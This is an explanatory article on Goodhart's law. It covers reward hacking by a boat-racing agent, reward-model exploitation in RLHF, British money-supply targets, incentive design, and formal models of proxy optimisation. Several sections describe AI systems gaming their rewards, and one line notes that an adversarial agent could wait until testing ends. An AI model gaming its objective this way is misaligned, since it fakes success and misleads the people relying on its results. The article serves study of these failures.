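# Goodhart's law: how optimised objectives lose track of real-world constraints, and the proposed remedies

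## Proxy objectives, true objectives and the constraints that link them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower remark about British monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply it to exam scores, citation counts, central banking and the training of AI systems. In these cases, somebody wants something that is hard to measure, so they try to raise a number that usually rises with it. But the two rise together only under certain conditions, which often nobody thought to write down, and strong enough optimisation can raise the number by breaking those conditions.

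In 2016 the AI company OpenAI was training agents to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. This training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (now usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course.

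OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that the company included in an internal benchmark for racing agents, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon, turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

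The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. In the boat race, it was a fast finish ahead of the field. The proxy objective, or proxy, is the measurable quantity that training increases instead, in this case the game score. A constraint is a limit that acceptable outcomes must respect, such as a budget, a physical law or an unstated condition of the task, and it binds when it restricts what happens. The score could stand in for racing only if the boat kept moving along the course to find new targets. Human players met this unstated constraint without thinking about it, because they had come to race. The boat broke it in the lagoon, where three targets kept reappearing.

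DeepMind (2020), another AI company, classed the boat's points as a shaping reward, which an agent collects on the way to the goal to make the task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, which roughly means that it rewards only changes in some fixed rating of the agent's situation. With potential-based shaping, a full circle in the lagoon would have earned no net reward. But this method needs a decent measure of progress towards the goal, which is easy to find in a boat race and much harder to find for most of what people want from AI systems.

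Optimisation pressure is how far a search or training process has changed behaviour to raise the proxy. A boat steered at random would rarely hold that circle in time with the targets, so a designer who watched only random or beginner play would have seen nothing wrong with the score.

### Less than promised, or worse than before

Goodhart's law covers two different kinds of failure. Suppose a firm hires the people with the best marks on an aptitude test. The new staff may be better than average but less good than their marks suggested. Or they may be worse than the staff the firm would have hired without the test, because the top scorers are mostly people who spent a year drilling for it. The firm should keep its hiring policy and lower its expectations in the first case, but select less strictly on marks in the second.

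El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model optimisation as keeping only the top fraction of options by proxy score, and examine how the correlation between proxy and goal among those options changes as the fraction shrinks. They call the law weak if the correlation drops to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the correlation among top scorers fades to zero while the goal keeps improving. This happens when the top scorers all have nearly the same score, so that luck accounts for most of the differences between them even though they are very good as a group. A fading correlation alone is therefore not a reason to stop selecting.

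A negative correlation between the proxy and the true objective at high proxy values is a reason to stop optimising, but the true objective may still be above its starting value. Overoptimisation begins when the true objective passes its peak and falls while the proxy still rises. Further optimisation may reach a break-even point, beyond which it would have been better not to optimise at all.

When the proxy is a reward, behaviour that scores well on it but does badly on the true objective is usually called reward hacking, a term that researchers have since defined formally. The boat is a clear example. OpenAI gave no figures for how the agent did earlier in training, so it is unclear whether it got worse at racing or never learned to race.

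### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the causes of Goodhart's law into four types. They describe a regulator who can act only on a proxy *M*, not directly on the true goal *G*, and who allows only states of the world in which *M* reaches some threshold.

The regressional mechanism requires only noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but a squad of the tallest will disappoint anyone who expects ability to match height exactly. Suppose *M* is *G* plus independent noise, and both *G* and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An option that scores 20 points above average on *M* is then, on average, only 10 points above average on *G*, and noise accounts for the other 10.

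Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Better statistics can at least make it predictable, and can sometimes reduce it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a quantity with variance 1, measured by a gauge that adds or subtracts 10 at even odds. Picking the highest reading rules out every option for which the gauge subtracted 10. But true values rarely fall outside the range of about −3 to 3, so a reading of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, and this reasoning removes nearly all of the noise. In regressional cases, the constraints linking the proxy to the true objective still hold and the proxy is about as good a guide as it ever was, so there is a fair case for not counting them as Goodhart's law.

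Extremal cases, in which selection pushes outcomes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal had been observed together, are more worrying. Sweetness was a decent guide to nourishing food while sugar was scarce, but it is a poor one in a supermarket. The constraint was scarcity, which nobody had to state because nobody could break it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the fitted relationship was too simple, like a curve that leaves out higher-order terms which dominate far from the data. In the other, the relationship itself changes outside the observed range, as when a wind gauge passes its design limit and starts to read low.

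The causal mechanism depends on the difference between selecting and intervening. Demski and Garrabrant's example is trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Picking the days with the most umbrellas is a good way to find rainy days, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. Umbrellas track rain only when people carry them because of the rain, and handing them out removes that condition. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest case is a teacher who alters grades, which breaks the link between exam results and what students know in the same way.

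Adversarial cases involve other agents with goals of their own. In a well-known but possibly apocryphal story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras measured progress against wild cobras only while all of them came from the wild. Breeding removed that constraint, and in the story there were more cobras at the end than at the start.

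Apart from noise, each mechanism works by removing a constraint that had kept the proxy and the goal aligned. Demski and Garrabrant present as their judgement that the four mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, from regressional to causal, extremal and then adversarial. If they are right, a remedy that passes its tests under weak optimisation has mostly been tested on the easy cases. Extremal failures can appear with little or no warning, and an adversary has good reason to wait until testing is over.

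The boat example could be classed as extremal, since circling the lagoon is far from how people play the game. It could also be classed as causal, since the agent raises the score by a route that bypasses racing. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. Asking which condition used to hold, and what removed it, is usually more useful than choosing a label.

### Rewards learned from people

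One of OpenAI's suggestions for the boat was to have people evaluate the agent's play, and the company thought a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) develops that idea into a full training procedure, now used mostly for language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how good people will find an answer. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In early 2023, much of the interest in how developers train language models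 after the initial training on text was in RLHF. It is now one part of that work, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

In this setting the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole answer is the action, if we treat it as a single act. The base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. The reward model gives each answer a single score. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, if one answer scores *d* higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is about 73 percent when *d* is 1.

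The reward model is learned, but it is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it typically fails. Early in training, higher scores do go with better answers. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features that human judges had tended to approve of, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. OpenAI had raised a similar concern in the boat post, which mentions that a reward function extrapolated by a neural network could have regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal.

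The standard defence is to charge for drift. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take an answer from the new policy and work out how many times likelier it is there than under the base policy. Take the natural logarithm of that ratio, then average over everything the new policy might produce:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy and *y* an answer. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are the same. If the base policy gave a particular answer one time in fifty and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

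RLHF then maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by λ. A high λ keeps the policy close to its starting point. Lowering λ lets the policy move further away to get a higher reward, and is therefore one way to increase the optimisation pressure.

### Three outputs and a misleading score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which the worst output gets the highest proxy score. For a single prompt, the base policy produces one of three outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality, meaning the chance that the output is acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent a spurious feature that human judges happened to reward. The outputs rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on that feature, so their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48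 and 0.64.

Nobody would notice the proxy's flaw from ordinary samples. Under the base policy, average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743, and the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88. The proxy ranks only one of the three pairs of outputs correctly (the first above the second), but those two outputs make up 98 percent of the base policy's samples.

The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/λ), where *r* is the output's proxy score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Gans works out the limit as λ goes to zero, where all the probability ends up on the third output and average quality falls to 0.4. The same formula gives the policy for intermediate values of λ.

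| λ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL (nats) | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

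Mild optimisation helps a good deal, mostly by moving probability from the second output to the first, the pair that the proxy ranks correctly. Quality peaks at about 0.86, near λ = 0.035, and the break-even point is at roughly λ = 0.008. The proxy column shows neither point. The average proxy score rises in every row, but only slightly once the second output has gone, because the only remaining gain is the 0.02 difference between the first output and the third.

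Gans's larger argument is that developers should often leave a model broad and apply preferences afterwards, for instance by drawing several outputs and using a scorer to pick among them. This helps when people's aims differ or change, but it doesn't correct a bad scorer. With these numbers, drawing four outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives an average quality of about 0.84. Drawing a hundred lowers the average to about 0.47, because a hundred draws will probably include the third output at least once.

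The constraint in this example is the rarity of the third output. The proxy score for that output was badly wrong from the start, but the error was harmless as long as the base policy hardly ever produced it. The KL divergence penalty counteracts the incentive to make that output more common, which is why a suitable λ works so well here. However, choosing that λ required the quality column, which nobody has in a real training run.

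*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general result of the same form, called Goldilocks' law. However little information a designer conveys about the true reward, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present level of performance. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. The first claim establishes that a suitable proxy exists, but does not specify which one to use or how limited the agent has to be.

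## British money-supply targets and the economics of rewarding a measure

Goodhart's 1975 remark grew out of a forecasting failure at the Bank of England, where he advised on monetary policy. The objective was low inflation, and the proxy for it was growth in the money supply, which the Bank could measure monthly and hoped to steer. M1, the narrow measure, covered cash and bank balances that people could spend at once. M3, the broad measure, added their other bank deposits, and sterling M3 excluded deposits in foreign currency.

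### An equation that held under the old rules

By the early 1970s the Bank's economists had equations relating the money people held to their income, prices and interest rates. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, sets out the usual form. People have a desired money balance, and each quarter they close part of the gap between what they hold and what they want:

ln M(t) = constant + b₁ ln Y(t) + b₂ ln P(t) + b₃ ln(1 + r(t)) + γ ln M(t−1)

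Here *M* is money held, *Y* real income, *P* the price level, *r* an interest rate and *t* the quarter. Hacche fitted the M3 equation to data from 1963 to 1971 and found that γ was 0.64, so holdings closed about 36 percent of the remaining gap each quarter. The standard error was just under 1 percent.

These results encouraged a change of policy. The Bank official John Fforde explains in *Setting monetary objectives* (1982) that M3 seemed to respond to changes in interest rates small enough for a government to tolerate. Interest rates could then replace the direct controls on lending that the Bank already disliked. Until September 1971, the authorities capped bank lending, and the main banks ran a cartel that fixed their rates on loans and deposits. A reform called Competition and Credit Control then ended both.

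M3 then grew much faster than expected. In 1974 Hacche compared the old equation's forecasts with actual M3 growth in the ten quarters after the reform. The equation underpredicted growth in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the standard error. The M1 equation had errors that large in only two quarters, so the general economic upheaval of those years is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

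Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, attributes much of the problem to the spread between the rate a firm pays on loans and the rate it earns on deposits. A firm with money on deposit and an unused overdraft can pay a bill from either, and its choice depends on the spread. The cartel had held the spread constant, so the old data contained no information about its effect. After 1971 the banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates and holding lending rates down. At times the spread turned negative, and firms could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This "merry-go-round" increased loans and M3 even though the firms bought nothing with the money.

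The fixed spread had kept M3 in line with spending. The Bank removed this constraint partly on the strength of an equation that economists had estimated while it was in force. Goodhart had foreseen part of the problem, and in February 1971 he advised colleagues to concentrate on M1 because M3 would mislead them after the reform. The Bank's paper to the Treasury included only a muted version of this advice, and the shift to M1 never happened.

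### The 1975 remark and the Lucas critique

Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Several countries had begun to target money growth, each using the measure that had tracked spending best, and the chosen measures seemed to have broken down worst. Some of this breakdown may have been regressional, since each country had picked the best of several noisy fits.

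The equation failed in 1972, after a change in the rules to which banks and firms were responding. People often describe the British case as banks gaming a target, but Britain published no money target until 1976.

The American economist Robert Lucas made this into a general criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. In the summary that Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives of the Lucas critique, a statistical relationship that depends on the policy in force cannot predict what a different policy would do. A simplified version of the M3 case shows why. Suppose that

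ln M = a + b ln Y − c·s

where *s* is the spread. While *s* stays fixed, an economist who leaves it out sees a stable relationship between money and income, because the term *c·s* is simply part of the constant. A reform that frees the spread moves the "constant". If *c* is 5 and the spread falls from 2 percent to −1 percent, *M* rises by about 16 percent with no change in income.

Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, because Lucas offered forecasters a remedy, which is to model how people would respond to the new policy. Goodhart thinks his own version is slightly more general because it also covers officials, who may change their behaviour or overlook manipulation so that they can claim to have met a target.

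Lucas's remedy was hard to apply. Hacche's forecasts improved when the equation included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, the tradable deposits that banks had begun to issue in competition with each other. Hacche still warned against relying on the new relationship. The Bank's economists had learned how people responded to one reform, and they went on to build a fuller model of money. Hotson (2010), who worked at the Bank, recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that further deregulation in the early 1980s upset that model's forecasts too.

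### The corset and the first targets

M3 grew by 28 percent in 1973. The prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted to slow its growth without raising interest rates, and Goodhart devised a way within days. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* describes the scheme, nicknamed the corset. Any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate, at first 8 percent over six months, had to lodge money with the Bank at no interest. The amount started at 5 percent of the excess and rose to 50 percent of anything beyond a higher threshold. This made bidding for more deposits unprofitable and the merry-go-round unattractive. The corset applied in three periods between December 1973 and June 1980.

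Published targets came in 1976, during a sterling crisis. In July the government announced that M3 should grow by 12 percent over the financial year, and in December, as it sought a loan from the International Monetary Fund, it set a range of 9 to 13 percent for sterling M3. It seems odd to have chosen the measure whose equation had failed. Hotson argues that the British targets never rested on an equation at all. Officials liked broad money because of an accounting identity:

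growth in sterling M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending in sterling + external flows

Limiting the left-hand side put pressure on government borrowing, and Hotson thinks the real purpose was to restrain public spending. Fforde also gives much of the credit to this political usefulness. The Governor gave a different account in a 1986 lecture, the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, saying that the authorities had chosen the objective because they believed money and spending had a reasonably predictable relationship. Both motives were probably present, and the political one did not depend on that relationship being predictable.

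From 1976 the corset also helped to determine whether the government met its target, but banks often found ways around it. Instead of lending to a company, a bank could guarantee the company's bill, a short-term IOU, which an outside investor would then buy. The company got its money and the investor held something about as safe and liquid as a certificate of deposit, but the transaction added nothing to sterling M3. According to the Bank of England, such bills held outside the banking system grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. Banks also appear to have built up their deposits when they expected the corset to return, so as to start from a higher base, and the Bank responded by backdating the base.

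The Bank judged that the corset had largely contained the growth of large deposits, though part of the improvement in the money figures was cosmetic. Officials could have counted the bills as money, as many analysts did, but the Bank suspected that controlling the bills would only have moved the business into channels that were harder to measure.

### The 1980 target and its failure

The government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, so banks could soon have avoided the corset by booking deposits abroad. Chancellor Geoffrey Howe announced in the March 1980 Budget that the corset would end in June (Hansard, 1980). The same speech launched the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, a four-year plan to reduce inflation by slowing money growth. Sterling M3 was to grow at an annual rate of 7 to 11 percent over the fourteen months to April 1981, and at about 6 percent by 1983–84. Howe warned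 that ending the corset would raise the figures as business returned to the banks.

The end of the corset swelled the money-supply figures more than the Bank of England had expected. Sterling M3 rose by over 5 percent in the month to mid-July. Howe told Parliament in December that it had grown by about 17 percent in the nine months to November (Hansard 1980). He put the underlying annual rate at about 20 percent after allowing for the corset.

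Following the target literally would have meant raising interest rates, but output was falling steeply and the pound was rising, both signs that policy was already tight. Companies were borrowing to stay in business, which added to sterling M3. Fforde recounts that the authorities cut interest rates from 17 percent to 16 in July, 14 in November and 12 the following March, although the target was still out of reach. A member of Parliament asked Howe whether inflation of about 20 percent would follow in 18 to 30 months, but by April 1982 inflation was below 10 percent.

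The Governor said in his 1986 lecture that the government had met only two of its last six annual targets for sterling M3, one of them after raising the range. Between the war and 1979, broad money had usually grown more slowly than spending. Since 1980 its velocity, the ratio of spending to money, had fallen by an average of 4 percent a year, as banks and building societies competed for savers and borrowers. Hansard records that the government in effect suspended the target in October 1985, when it judged that other indicators did not justify the tightening needed to meet it. In March 1987 it set no explicit target for broad money but kept one for M0, a very narrow measure (Hansard, 1987).

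### Several indicators, then inflation itself

The authorities' first remedy was to watch more indicators. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1982) reports that the 1982 Budget set a single range of 8 to 12 percent for three measures of money, one narrow and two broad. Officials also considered the exchange rate, real interest rates, asset prices and total spending. A distortion in one measure, like the one the corset had caused, no longer had to determine policy. But financial deregulation inflated the broad measures together, so they were not independent checks. Officials also had half a dozen indicators with no fixed weights, so they could usually find one to support what they already wanted to do.

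Fforde saw this danger and thought only the exchange rate could become a new overriding constraint, though not yet. Britain tried this in 1990 by joining the European exchange rate mechanism. Sterling left on 16 September 1992, after a $22 billion intervention by the Bank of England failed to hold its value, according to the Economics Observatory.

That October the government adopted a target for inflation itself, at first a range of 1 to 4 percent. In 1997 it gave the Bank control of interest rates and set the target at 2.5 percent. It also required the Governor to write an open letter to the Chancellor whenever inflation was more than one percentage point above or below the target, explaining why and what the Bank intended to do about it.

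An inflation target did not depend on the unstable link between money growth and inflation. Velocity could change without making the target meaningless, and the Bank of England could still study the money figures without having to hit a target for them. Open letters explaining missed inflation targets let the Bank tolerate a temporary miss, for example after a jump in oil prices, while making it give its reasons in public. The letters' usefulness depends on how well other people can judge those reasons.

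Two problems remained. Changes in interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect on inflation, so the Bank has to set rates using forecasts, which depend on estimated relationships of the kind Lucas criticised. A consumer price index is also a proxy for the health of the economy. British inflation stayed fairly close to target in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, while banks took on the risks that led to it.

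### Campbell, Strathern and the question of priority

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more social decisions rely on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's remark did not cover this distortion of the process. For example, coaching pupils for a test makes the test a worse measure of what they know, and it may also make their education worse.

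The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had put it in similar words a year earlier. Strathern's sentence applies to any measure in any institution, and it drops Goodhart's "tend to". This makes it easier to remember but also to refute, because some measures remain fairly good after they become targets.

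Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell's law came before Goodhart's, with versions going back to 1969. Goodhart presented his in a 1975 talk, and Lucas's critique and Campbell's familiar wording both date from 1976. Campbell has the better claim to the general idea, and Goodhart to the narrower point about statistical relationships that policymakers use for control.

### Paying for one task out of two

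Unlike these statements, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives a way to work out how strongly to reward a measure. Economists had usually explained weak performance pay by risk, because a bonus tied to a noisy result makes a worker's income depend on luck. Holmström and Milgrom added that most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure, and that a bonus for one task affects the effort a worker puts into the others.

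Take a teacher who divides effort between material that will be on a test, *a*, and everything else worth teaching, *b*. The school can measure only *a*, and pays a bonus of *w* for each unit of it. The teacher also gets satisfaction worth 6 from each unit of either kind of effort, and finds each task more tiring the more of the other there is to do. The teacher therefore chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

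w·a + 6(a + b) − ½(a² + b² + ab)

The solution is a = 4 + 4w/3 and b = 4 − 2w/3. Suppose a good education needs both kinds of teaching, so its value is *a* times *b*.

| Bonus *w* | Tested effort *a* | Untested effort *b* | Value *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because it increases the teacher's total effort. Once the bonus exceeds 1.5, further increases lose more in untested teaching than they gain in tested teaching. At 3, the school is no better off overall than with no bonus, although test results are twice as good. If the school must also compensate the teacher for the extra strain, measured in the same units, the best bonus falls to about 0.86.

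In Holmström and Milgrom's starkest case, a worker cares only about total effort and, under a flat wage, will divide it as the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, moves all the effort to that task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus is zero, even if the worker does not mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest redesigning jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

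The argument for weak incentives depends on the teacher's willingness to do some good work unpaid. Without the satisfaction term, effort on untested teaching, *b*, would be zero whatever the bonus, and a lower bonus rate, *w*, would only reduce effort on tested teaching, *a*. The school can set a sensible bonus without measuring *b* in each classroom, but it needs a rough idea of how much the untested teaching is worth and how easily effort moves away from it.

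### Proxy failure in brains and birds

John, Caldwell and colleagues argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) that the same risk exists in any goal-directed system, including biological ones. In their scheme, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. If the proxy is imperfect, this pressure tends to make it a worse guide to the goal. This can happen even if the agents don't understand the proxy or intend to exploit it, as long as they vary and the ones that score well become more common.

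Early pregnancy is one example. The embryo produces a hormone that signals its viability, and the mother's body tends to end pregnancies in which the signal is weak. Embryos that make more of the hormone are more likely to survive, whether or not they are healthier, so over many generations selection can raise hormone levels without improving health. The peacock's tail is a similar case, because peahens choose mates by a display that has grown large and burdensome.

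The word "goal" is questionable here because natural selection does not aim at anything. Whether the tail has failed as a proxy depends on what a biologist decides the peahen's choice is for. If the goal is vigorous offspring, an exaggerated tail may be a poor guide. But Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1930 that a female who picks an attractive mate tends to have attractive sons, who leave more descendants. If the goal is more descendants, the tail still works as a proxy, even if it is useless otherwise.

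Amotz Zahavi had already proposed in 1975 that such proxies can stay reliable under selection. He argued that a display can remain honest because it is a handicap, since growing a huge tail would harm a weak male more than a strong one. John and colleagues claim only that failure is an inherent risk, which is compatible with Zahavi's argument. Whether a given proxy fails depends partly on the pressure they describe and partly on how much harder it is for a poor candidate than a good one to produce the same score.

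## A model in which whatever the objective omits is driven to its minimum

The teacher with a test bonus neglected other lessons because they drew on the same energy as test preparation. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) build a general model of this competition for resources. They ask when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before, and by how much.

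In the model, a state of the world *s* is a list of numbers, one for each of the *L* attributes that people care about. The true objective is utility, U(s), which rises whenever any attribute rises. A cost function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Once C(s) reaches 0, one attribute can therefore increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

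The designer cannot describe every attribute to the AI system, so they give it a proxy that depends on only some of them. Like utility, the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The system changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run it raises the proxy as far as feasibility allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route. The system stays within the physical limit on resources but breaks the unstated constraint that the other attributes should stay at decent levels.

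### Why the other attributes reach their lower bounds

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

To prove this, suppose the system has settled on a state in which some attribute the proxy omits, say community well-being, is still above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly reduces the cost, which depends on every attribute, but leaves the proxy unchanged. That leaves room for a small increase in an attribute that the proxy does include. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the system would not have settled on the original one.

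The argument applies to any proxy that leaves something out, however sensibly the designer chose it, but it does not show that the omission causes harm. If an omitted attribute adds little to utility for the resources it uses, the best feasible state may have that attribute at its minimum anyway.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses content for users. Utility is the sum of four attributes the designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is very hard. The designers use revenue plus engagement as their proxy.

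Suppose the lower bounds are zero and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. The table shows a route in which the system treats revenue and engagement, the two attributes in its objective, alike. It cuts diversity and well-being equally, and only when necessary.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
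|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, so the system can raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 without reducing diversity or well-being. Further gains require trade-offs, which at first raise utility because revenue and engagement are scarce while diversity and well-being are plentiful. Utility peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state, and overoptimisation begins there. At (7, 7, 1, 1), utility is back at its starting level. From that point to the end, the proxy rises by 1 percent and utility falls by nearly 2 points.

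The system could take other routes, such as cutting diversity long before it needs the resources, but they all end at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The end point depends on which attributes the proxy includes. If the designers optimised revenue alone, the system would finish at (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. If they could measure diversity as well, it would finish with three attributes at 5.77 and well-being at zero. The utility would then be 17.3, still higher than at the starting point.

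### The compactness theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. They call optimisation *u*-costly if utility ends up at or below *u* whenever the proxy converges to its highest feasible value. (If the proxy only keeps coming back towards that value, utility need only keep coming back to *u* or lower.) The theorem is that, for a given utility function and cost function, these two statements are equivalent:

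- For every number *u*, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every number *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that depends on fewer than *L* attributes, and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly if the lower bound of *k* is below *B*.

A set of this kind is compact if it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. The first statement therefore means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, it either requires more resources than are available or becomes worse than *u*. The lower bounds appear only in the second statement.

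To see why the first statement implies the second, pick a standard *u* and an unmentioned attribute *k*. Compactness ensures that *k* has a lowest value among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*, and that one of these states has the highest proxy score. Suppose the lower bound of *k* is below that lowest value. Then the earlier swap also works at the highest-scoring state, where lowering *k* slightly allows a slightly higher score. The system can therefore reach scores that no state with utility of at least *u* can match, and once it does, utility is below *u*. Conversely, if the set of these states is unbounded in some direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that leads the system in that direction while utility keeps returning to *u* or higher.

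They also give a condition that is easier to check. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. Suppose that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the extra cost of an increase never drops below some positive minimum. Then compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero. Diminishing returns or rising costs can produce this pattern, and both are common.

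The recommender illustrates the first theorem better than the second. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The example therefore makes sense only with lower bounds at zero or above, and with those bounds utility cannot become arbitrarily low.

### Two objections to compactness

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

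It is too weak because the harm depends on very low bounds. Neth's example has two attributes, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. Utility is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so compactness holds. In the best state, both attributes are about 3.32 and utility is 6.64. If the proxy is *x* alone, the system ends with *y* at zero and *x* at about 4.25.

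From a start at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so the same proxy and the same final state leave people slightly better off. This happens because *y* cannot fall below its lower bound. If *y* could fall below about −0.26, the second case would also end in a loss, and for utility to reach −100, *y* would have to fall to about −104. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that at least one bound must be low enough, but this leaves open whether any real attribute can fall that far. Losing content diversity probably does no further harm once every item is the same, while the minimum for a person's health is much worse.

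Compactness is too strong an assumption because it rules out any utility function with a floor. If utility can never drop below some number *u*, every affordable state has utility of at least *u*. These states extend downwards without limit when their lower bounds are ignored, so the set is not compact. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every pair of states as before, so optimising *x* from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but the theorem no longer applies. Some decision theorists also reject unbounded utility because it causes problems in choices under uncertainty.

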